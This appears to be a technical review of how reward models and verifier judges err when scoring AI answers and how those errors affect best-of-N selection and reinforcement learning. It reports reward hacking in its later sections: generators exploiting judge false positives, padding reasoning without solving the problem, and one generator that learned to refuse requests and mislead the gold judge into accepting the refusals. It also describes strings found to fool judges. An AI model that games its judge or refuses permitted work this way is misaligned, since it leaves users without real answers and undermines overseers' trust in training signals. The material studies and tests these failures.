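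Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference may be harmless, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF, +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena figure is a clear exception, though it may be based on little more than 100 examples.

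The study measures agreement with the user, not correctness, and many mathematics questions contain no claim to agree with. But the researchers point out that harmless labels could still produce a faulty judge. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, people may have good reasons to prefer agreement, and a reward model may then learn to score agreement highly even when the claim is invalid. Testing this would require training reward models on data with different shares of invalid claims.

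### Expert and crowd labels

Preference labels also depend on who provides them. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two experts labelled every pair. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

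A reward model that perfectly reproduced the crowd's choices would therefore pick a different winner from the experts on about one in eleven of these pairs. The rate at which it would prefer a wrong answer may differ, because the labels record overall preference and both answers in a pair may be correct. The experts may also have been wrong sometimes.

These differences are easy to overlook because they largely cancel out in averages. The expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six models in the dataset. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, so agreement on the ranking is no evidence that its training labels are reliable.

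Jha also tested three open-weight language models as judges. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained the models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha didn't have the information about the training data needed to test this.

Some datasets use labels from language models instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 labelled two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, but chose the better answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A reward model trained on these labels could learn GPT-4's mistakes and preferences.

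### A preference for familiar text

People may also prefer text that reads the way they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, a language model without preference training, gives to its text. Their model of the reward for an answer y to a question x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π(y|x) + ε(x),

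where r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, π is the base model's probability, α is the strength of the bias and ε is a noise term that depends only on the question. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

The researchers estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and compared the answers' average log-probability per token. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17–19 percentage points greater when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

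The same bias could lower the score of a valid but unusual solution. Suppose its average log-probability per token is 0.5 lower than that of a conventional solution. With α = 0.57, the bias lowers its score by 0.285 points, so by the Bradley–Terry formula annotators would prefer an equally good conventional solution 57% of the time. That rate would be the same if the conventional solution contained an error they missed, and a reward model that fits their choices would then score the wrong solution above the correct one.

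The HelpSteer analysis covers general requests and compares answers with equal correctness ratings, so it can't show whether familiar wording outweighs an error or whether a valid proof loses points for using an unusual method. Typical answers may also be easier to understand, so their higher helpfulness ratings needn't reflect bias.

Rewording ordinary mathematics solutions hardly changed the scores of the two process reward models described earlier. But those models learned from step labels, and reward models trained on preferences may behave differently. Researchers could test whether the labels matter by retraining a judge on pairs that don't favour typical text and checking whether unusual valid solutions then score higher.

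### How developers label steps

Process reward models need a label for each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues published their 800,000 human labels as a dataset called PRM800K, in which people marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use an automatic method, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes:

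1. Cut off a solution after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model continue from there several times until it reaches a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
4. Label the step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

Some developers use the share of successful continuations as the label instead. A binary search finds the first error by testing the middle of the solution and then searching only the half that contains it. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests rather than 16.

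Labeling a step by sampling continuations from it measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A continuation may notice a mistake and fix it, or reach the right answer by luck. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of continuations, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the wrong step will be labeled correct.

The method can also penalise a correct step if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. If only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight sampled continuations will fail 66% of the time. A correct step in an unusual method could be especially likely to be penalised, because the model may be unable to finish the argument.

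Requiring more successful continuations would give less credit to wrong steps but penalise more correct ones. When the Qwen team at Alibaba tried this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the judges got worse as the number required rose. *SCAN* (2025) describes the noise in such labels as considerable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the labels still depend on the final answer.

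### Training judges on different step labels

The Qwen team also tested whether labels matter by training process reward models on different sets of labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once by having a language model check every step, and trained a model on each set. They trained two more models, one on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset with continuation labels, and one on PRM800K.

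The table shows ProcessBench results on its hardest problems, which come from the Olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH. "First error found" is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge identified the first wrong step, and "correct solutions passed" is the share of correct solutions in which it flagged no errors. The last column gives F1, here the harmonic mean of these two percentages, averaged over all four problem sets.

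| Training labels | Solutions | First error found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Language model checks | 860,000 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the clearest evidence because only the labels differ. The judge trained on continuation labels rejected 46% of the correct solutions, while the judge trained on labels from a language model that checked the steps rejected 5%. On the easy GSM8K problems, the figures were 9% and 1%. This would happen if continuations from correct steps often fail on hard problems.

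The judge trained on PRM800K's human labels found the most errors despite having the least training data. But PRM800K's solutions also differ from those in the other datasets, so the labels may not account for the whole advantage.

Continuation labels do especially badly when a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. The paper's figures imply that the judge trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in about 4% of them, while the judge trained on PRM800K found it in about 33%. The automatic method has difficulty labeling these solutions correctly because the right answer is known to be reachable from the faulty step.

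To remove unreliable labels, the Qwen team kept only solutions for which the continuation labels and the language model's labels put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data. A judge trained on it did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *DuaShepherd* that human labels of correctness and continuation labels of a solution's potential contain different useful information. They trained two judges from the same language model, one on PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd. On ProcessBench, the PRM800K judge had an average F1 score of 57.5 and the Math-Shepherd judge had 25.3.

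Multiplying the two judges' scores raised F1 to 63.0, and a single model trained to predict both scores reached 65.5 when its two outputs were multiplied. So the continuation labels improved error detection when combined with human labels, though they were a poor substitute on their own. Multiplication could still penalise a valid but unusual method. A step with a correctness score of 0.9 but a potential of 0.2, perhaps because the judge can't predict how the argument will continue, would get a combined score of 0.18.

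### Judges that accept plausible wrong steps

Even accurate step labels can be unbalanced. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. Both can be true because a solution whose first error is in step 8 still contains seven correct steps.

The researchers argue that this imbalance leads judges to score plausible wrong steps too highly. Developers usually train a process reward model on each step separately, which pushes its score towards the probability that the step is correct. If 73% of the steps in a group are correct and the model can't tell which, its training loss is lowest when it scores them all 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts every wrong step in the group.

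On PRMBench, a test of step-level judging, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69% of wrong steps and GPT-4o accepted 42%. GenPRM-7B, a generative judge, accepted only 26% of wrong steps but rejected 48% of correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, changes the training in three ways:

- The judge learns from pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same beginning of a solution. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss.
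- Extra pairs use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. This raised the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels.
- Training starts with pairs that the judge already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones. It leaves out pairs in which the wrong step scores higher.

The table shows the effect of retraining Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, measured on PRMBench in percent.

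| Training | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original judge) | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Separate steps, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| Paired steps, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| Paired steps, easy to hard, 12,000 pairs | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1 | 12.7 |

PRISM cut the false positive rate by 22 percentage points but almost tripled the false negative rate. It also had a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across different thresholds, so a stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the change. Between the first and last rounds of training, the false positive rate of a second judge, ReasonEval-7B, also fell, from 78.8% to 61.7%, while its false negative rate rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

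The rise in false negatives, which the paper calls marginal, is large in absolute numbers because most steps are correct. The reported precision implies that about 86% of the test steps were correct. At that rate, PRISM would accept about 31 fewer wrong steps and reject about 72 more correct ones in every 1,000 steps.

PRISM training also made the judge reject more correct answers when it graded whole solutions. On ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems, the last reported round of training lowered the share of correct solutions the judge passed from 85.5% to 72.6%. It raised the share of faulty solutions in which the judge found the first error from 54.6% to 58.5%.

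Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives the worse problem. If a generator can produce many candidates, they argue, rejecting some correct ones only slows the search, whereas accepting wrong ones limits how reliable the selected answer can be. This assumes another correct answer will eventually pass. More candidates won't help if the judge rejects every solution that uses a particular method and the generator can solve the problem only by that method.

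The extra training pairs could cause this kind of rejection. PRISM labels a step as wrong if it comes too early, even if it is true and follows from the earlier steps. In the paper's example, a solution to a quadratic equation gives the root before the intermediate simplifications. A judge trained on such pairs might learn to reject terse but valid arguments, such as those of the experts described earlier. The PRISM experiments don't measure this effect separately.

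These results also give only limited support to the claim that imbalance causes the false positives. Each training pair contains one correct and one wrong step, so the data are balanced, yet training on the steps separately lowered the false positive rate by only 2.3 points. This may be because it is hard to undo a bias by retraining a finished judge. Agrawal and colleagues measured the imbalance in PRM800K, whereas the Qwen team had trained the original judge on its own filtered continuation labels. A stronger test would be to train new judges from the same language model with the same loss, varying only the share of wrong steps in the data.

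## What happens when models are selected or trained on the scores

The error rates so far come from fixed sets of answers, so they can understate the harm from using a judge's scores to select or train models. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score favors answers that the judge overrates as well as correct ones. Training a generator on the scores makes it produce overrated answers more often. In the rewording experiment described earlier, wording affected the scores much more once a generator had trained on them.

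### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose half of a generator's answers to a question are wrong, and the judge scores 1% of these wrong answers above every correct one. This flaw looks minor on a fixed set of answers, but the judge ranks a wrong answer first whenever the samples include one of these. The chance of that is 5% with 10 samples, 39% with 100 and 87% with 400.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a judge on solutions labelled by their final answers and had it choose among new ones. With a 6-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then started to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding solutions that fool the judge eventually outweighed the benefits of a longer search.

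Other judges have remained useful with more candidates. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a process reward model to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH. The chosen solutions were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single sample. The paper reports results only for 1,024 candidates, so a smaller number might have worked as well or better.

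If a judge only accepts or rejects, a user can keep sampling until it accepts something. Let p be the chance that an accepted answer is correct, calculated as before, and q the share of answers that the judge accepts. If finding no accepted answer counts as a failure, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N samples is

p × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

More samples bring the second factor close to 1 but leave the first unchanged. So p is a ceiling on accuracy, which is why Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives the worse problem. Their claim that false negatives only slow the search is true only if the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If 20% of answers are correct and both error rates are 10%, the ceiling is 69%. Raising the false negative rate to 50% lowers it to 56%, because the judge accepts fewer correct answers and just as many wrong ones. With that 50% rate and no false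 positives, the ceiling would be 100%, but ten samples would yield an accepted answer only 65% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests rather than a judge model. Each generator wrote at least 200 programs for every HumanEval problem. A program was accepted if it passed the benchmark's standard tests, and counted as correct if it passed a much larger set of tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

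The share of accepted programs that were wrong was larger for weaker generators. In many cases, a weak generator given unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o given one attempt.

Wrong programs also made up a larger share of the accepted ones as the number of attempts grew. Generators solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard problems. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct program and a 4% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If attempts continue until 20 such problems each have an accepted program, about 4 of those programs will be correct and 16 will be wrong.

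When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four generators tested, even with no penalty for computation. The exact limit depends on the penalty for wrong programs and on the generator. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some generators than for others.

Judges can also do worse at selection than their results on pairs suggest. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found that they did worse at picking a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it against one alternative at a time. Some drop is expected because, if a judge prefers the correct answer in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, the correct answer beats all of five alternatives only 59% of the time.

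Tied scores are another problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the same top score. The choice is then random, with an expected quality of about 0.74, even if the judge's scores track quality well across different questions.

### How much of the training signal survives random errors

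In reinforcement learning, a generator answers each question several times, a judge assigns each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. GRPO, a common method, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same question, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Write FNR for the false negative rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

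J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as FPR + J × c, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant FPR and leaves J times the signal that an error-free judge would give.

The language-model judge has a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50. Correct answers score 0.838 on average and wrong ones 0.336. If half the answers in a group are correct, the group average is 0.587, so correct answers score on average 0.25 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. With an error-free judge, both distances would be 0.5.

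Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during GRPO training:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive as long as the generator produces both correct and wrong answers, so wrong answers gradually disappear if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change.

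For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so a negative J means an AUC below 0.5. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts 40% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones, has a J of −0.15. Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, its effect depends on J within each question. A judge with an overall J of 0.5 may have a negative J on the hardest questions, and training would then make wrong answers to those questions more common.

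Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped unit test results at random to produce chosen error rates and ran each setting five times. The generator solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
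| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing generators may write longer answers that exceed the length limit and get no reward, which would lower J further.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper says this supports its result on convergence rates, but that result implies the opposite late in training, when wrong answers disappear faster if the judge's only errors are false positives. The formula does fit the finding early in training. If 12.8% of answers are correct, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so J/σ is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives, and learning starts faster.

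The model also predicts that a judge with any positive J eventually produces the same accuracy as an error-free one, but real training may not reach that accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this using reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR) on two small Qwen models and GSM8K. The accuracy loss from random errors persisted even when the models generated many more answers per question. This doesn't refute the prediction for unlimited training time, but it suggests that extra computation may be a poor substitute for a better judge.

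Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with this penalty settles at a mix of correct and wrong answers that depends on J, so even unlimited training wouldn't close the gap.

### Errors that a generator can learn to produce

The formula for J assumes that a generator can't influence which of its wrong answers the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies in October 2026 and concluded that whether this assumption holds matters more than the error rate. They call an error random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. A generator can learn to exploit a systematic false positive if it produces answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

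Suppose a judge accepts all correct answers, and accepts wrong ones only if they have a certain feature. If 1% of wrong answers have it at first, J starts at 0.99. Each question takes different work to answer correctly, but the same feature earns a reward on every question, so training can spread it quickly. Once every wrong answer has the feature, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0. All answers then get the same reward, so training no longer favours correct ones.

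*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used hand-made error patterns on a simple task and found all three outcomes. Neither the overall error rate nor J was a good predictor of which would occur. In similar controlled arithmetic tasks, Gupta and Joshi found that training with an error-free judge led to an accuracy of 85.6%, while training with a judge that had one learnable false positive led to 0.6%, and with a different one, 64.3%. The generator didn't learn to exploit a third false positive, which worked only half the time.

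Natural judges have such weaknesses too. Some accept answers without any content, and five of ten training runs against one such judge collapsed.

A generator trained with a process reward model can raise its reward by writing more high-scoring steps, because standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all later steps. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, generators therefore learned to write introductory reasoning, which scored well, without solving the problem. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum removed the benefit of adding steps. The generators then became about as accurate as those trained with an answer key, in roughly 30% as many training steps.

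Even this version was vulnerable to some false positives. Adding 10% of answer-key rewards reduced the problem and gave the best results, with an average accuracy of 53.3% on five benchmarks. But Cheng and colleagues also found that wrongly accepted answers could make training collapse within five updates.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training on a fixed judge makes a generator worse. They assume the judge accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so the average reward is the share of answers accepted, correct or not.

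Suppose the judge rejects only wrong answers. Before training, it accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. After training, it accepts 80%, but half of those are wrong. The reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, while correctness has fallen from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls when the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the higher acceptance rate.

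Two effects can increase the share of a model's answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge. These answers contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so an increase can lead to further increases. An update that makes correct answers more likely may also make accepted wrong answers more likely, because both share features that rejected answers lack. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and stop the growth.

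The results of the researchers' simulations depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Developers can't tell from the training record alone whether the judge is rewarding wrong answers. If the generator, questions and judge's rewards are the same, training produces the same answers, updates and reward curves whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Any alarm based only on this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

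Moya and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for remedies, showing that no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee accepting fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of correct ones. The limit doesn't apply to someone who checks whether the recorded answers are correct, because that adds information the judge didn't supply.

The paper calls such a check an audit. Its method uses audits of accepted answers to estimate which changes to the generator would make accepted errors less likely, then removes the part of that correction that would affect the overall acceptance rate. The remaining correction shifts probability from accepted errors to correct answers.

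To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with those two right and the others wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

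J would not have given much warning. The researchers prepared the generator with 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the judge accepted and 40% wrong answers that it rejected. If the generator reproduced that mix, J was 0.57 when training began, higher than for the MATH-500 judge above.

The audit results are encouraging but come from a favourable case. The judge accepted one obvious kind of error, so auditing a quarter of the answers revealed plenty of examples. A judge of proofs may accept many kinds of error, some rare, and human auditors may also miss some.

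### Judges that reason before scoring

Improving a judge's agreement on a fixed test doesn't guarantee better training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, whose scores counted as the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained generators on the smaller judges' scores and had the gold judge score the results. The tasks were general requests, many without a single correct answer.

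The table shows each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | stayed low |
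| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Almost all the generators eventually got close to the highest possible score from the judge that trained them. When that judge didn't use reasoning, the generator's scores from the gold judge eventually fell. This happened with training judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though the decline came later with larger ones. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still failed in training.

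The last two rows also show a failure, despite their rising scores. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the generator declined the request and misled the gold judge into treating the refusal as appropriate. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop it.

The same generator also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A second judge model may accept the same errors as the first, so it is not a reliable check, even if it is stronger and comes from another company.

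### Remedies and the errors they address

When a judge is better at finding errors than at confirming correct answers, its rejections may still be useful. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with NOPO, a method that makes a model less likely to produce rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones.

Lowering the probability of rejected answers raises the probability of others, which may be just as bad. NOPO has two safeguards against this. The penalty on an answer fades once the answer is much less likely than it was under the original generator. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of answers to the question that the judge accepted. If the judge accepted 4 of 16 answers, the weight is 0.25, and if it accepted none, the generator learns nothing from that question.

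Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on programming, logic and mathematics. They measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct. For Qwen3-4B, the average over five benchmarks was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO.

Most of that gain came from tasks with unit tests or fixed constraints, which never rejected a correct answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B judged its own answers and rejected only 12.5% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 46% of those it accepted. These figures imply a false negative rate of about 0.5% and a J of 0.12. NOPO reached 75.3% on this benchmark, against 74.4% for GRPO, but did slightly worse than GRPO with the larger Qwen3-8B.

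NOPO is also a poor choice for someone who wants only one answer. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, it raised accuracy on a single attempt from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. With 512 attempts, NOPO produced at least one correct program for 67.0% of problems and GRPO for 48.5%, but picking out the correct program again requires a judge with few false positives.

Another remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does. A standard correction replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. With a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, an accepted answer counts as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with an error-free judge. However, the individual rewards are noisier, and the noise grows as J approaches zero.

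This correction assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested the correction against false positives that a generator can learn to produce, and only seven that tested any defence against such errors during training. In one of the seven, researchers retrained a judge on false positives they had found. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other wrong answers that the retrained judge accepted 9–31% of the time.

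In another study, an error-free judge replaced the faulty one at intervals during training. Where progress would have plateaued, using the error-free judge every 10 steps was enough to make it only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps.

### Correct answers that training removes

False negatives are usually less dangerous than learnable false positives because they don't reward wrong behaviour, but they still hinder training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which fixing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. In another study, false negatives that covered a whole type of question stopped the model from improving on that type.

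A generator can sometimes adapt to false negatives by changing its format or language, which is harmless if the answers stay correct. Adapting is harder if the judge rejects a valid method, because the generator then has to solve the problem another way.

When a judge's scores are used only to select the best of several answers, rejecting a valid method affects that choice but doesn't change the generator. During training, each rejection makes the generator less likely to use the method again. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that even with an error-free judge, a generator will settle on the correct method it used most often at the start. A judge that rejects unusual methods would make it settle sooner.

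The loss may be hard to detect afterwards. If the generator has stopped using the method, its new answers contain few solutions that the judge would wrongly reject, so the judge's measured false negative rate can fall even though its bias against the method hasn't changed.

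## How to test a particular judge for the mismatch

Published error rates are a poor guide to a particular judge, because they depend on the questions, the generator and the standard of correctness. It is better to test the judge on the kind of answers it will score. Most of the effort goes into labelling, since someone has to establish which answers are correct.

### Choosing a standard and collecting answers

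Testers first need to write down what counts as correct. If only the final answer matters, an answer key may be enough. If the argument has to be valid, labellers also need rules for skipped steps, harmless slips and errors that the solution later corrects. A test that uses only an answer key can't detect a judge that accepts bad arguments for right answers.

The test answers should come from the same generator whose answers the judge will score in use. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) requires this for measuring false positives, because a judge that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

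The within-question AUC needs both correct and wrong answers to each question. If a generator is right half the time, eight answers will include at least one of each kind 99% of the time. This drops to 57% if the generator is right 90% of the time, and to 15% if it is right 2% of the time. Without extra samples on very easy and very hard questions, the AUC mostly describes questions of medium difficulty.

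One generator's answers may all use similar methods and wording, so the test should also include human-written solutions and valid solutions that use other methods. Their results should be reported separately because they also differ in style. Some of the human-written solutions should be wrong. If the judge gives low scores to correct and wrong human solutions alike, it is probably penalizing their style rather than their method.

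### Labelling without the scores

Labellers should not see the judge's scores or verdicts, because seeing them makes labellers more likely to agree with the judge, which then looks more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check recommendations against product catalogues, and lists as a limitation that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

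When labels and verdicts disagree, testers may want to recheck the labels. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of agreements, and again hides the verdicts.

A program can label short answers, but its labels need checking too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Labels from such a program can inflate a judge's measured false positive rate, because a correct answer that the program rejects counts as a false positive when the judge accepts it.

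### Error rates and their intervals

A single summary figure can hide errors that cancel out. In the recommendation study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but the rate it reported was only 4 percentage points too low. A test should therefore report both error rates, along with the within-question AUC if anyone will use the scores for ranking.

Both rates also need confidence intervals. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers and its errors are independent, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.21 to 0.39. But a judge that accepts one wrong answer to a question is often more likely to accept another to the same question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on answers to the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 100 wrong answers to 25 questions carry only about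 as much information as 39 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 0.16 to 0.44.

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this:

1. Draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the answers to each question drawn.
3. Recalculate both error rates and the within-question AUC.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of each result as its interval.

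Resampling single answers instead would treat eight answers to one question like answers to eight questions, which usually makes the intervals too narrow.

Rare errors are hard to find this way. Even if the judge accepts none of 100 independent wrong answers, its false positive rate could be as high as 3%. In the earlier example of picking the best of many answers, 1% of wrong answers had a flaw, and a random sample of 100 wrong answers would include none of those 37% of the time.

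Testers can look for such flaws by having the judge score thousands of unlabelled answers and then labelling only the highest-scoring ones. These labels can't count towards the error rates, because the testers used the judge's own scores to choose which answers to label.

### Reading the worst mistakes

The next step is to read the wrong answers with the highest scores and the correct answers with the lowest. Comparing scores within each question avoids selecting mostly from questions where all the scores are high or all are low. The wrong answers may share a feature, such as a skipped step or a confident appeal to a known theorem. The low-scoring correct answers may be unusually short or use a method missing from the rubric.

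These patterns are only hypotheses until testers count the same feature in other answers. If 70% of the high-scoring wrong answers skip a step, but so do 70% of the high-scoring correct ones, skipped steps don't explain the errors. Reading the answers also can't show which feature affected the score, so testers next edit answers and score them again.

| Change to a solution | Expected result if the judge scores correctness | What the test can miss |
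|---|---|---|
| Plant an error in a correct solution | The score falls clearly | A generator's own errors, which may be harder to spot |
| Delete an essential condition or step | The score falls | Omissions in topics the test doesn't cover |
| Reword it but keep the argument | The score hardly changes | Wording that a generator would discover only in training |
| Replace the method with another valid one | The judge still accepts it | Valid methods that nobody included |
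| Replace it with a symbol or stock phrase | The judge rejects it | Other empty responses that the judge accepts |

Someone has to check that each edit worked as intended, because a rewording can accidentally introduce an error and a planted error may not affect the conclusion.

A few standard phrases also test the last kind only weakly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings that would fool it. These strings pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, since a generator may never produce those strings.

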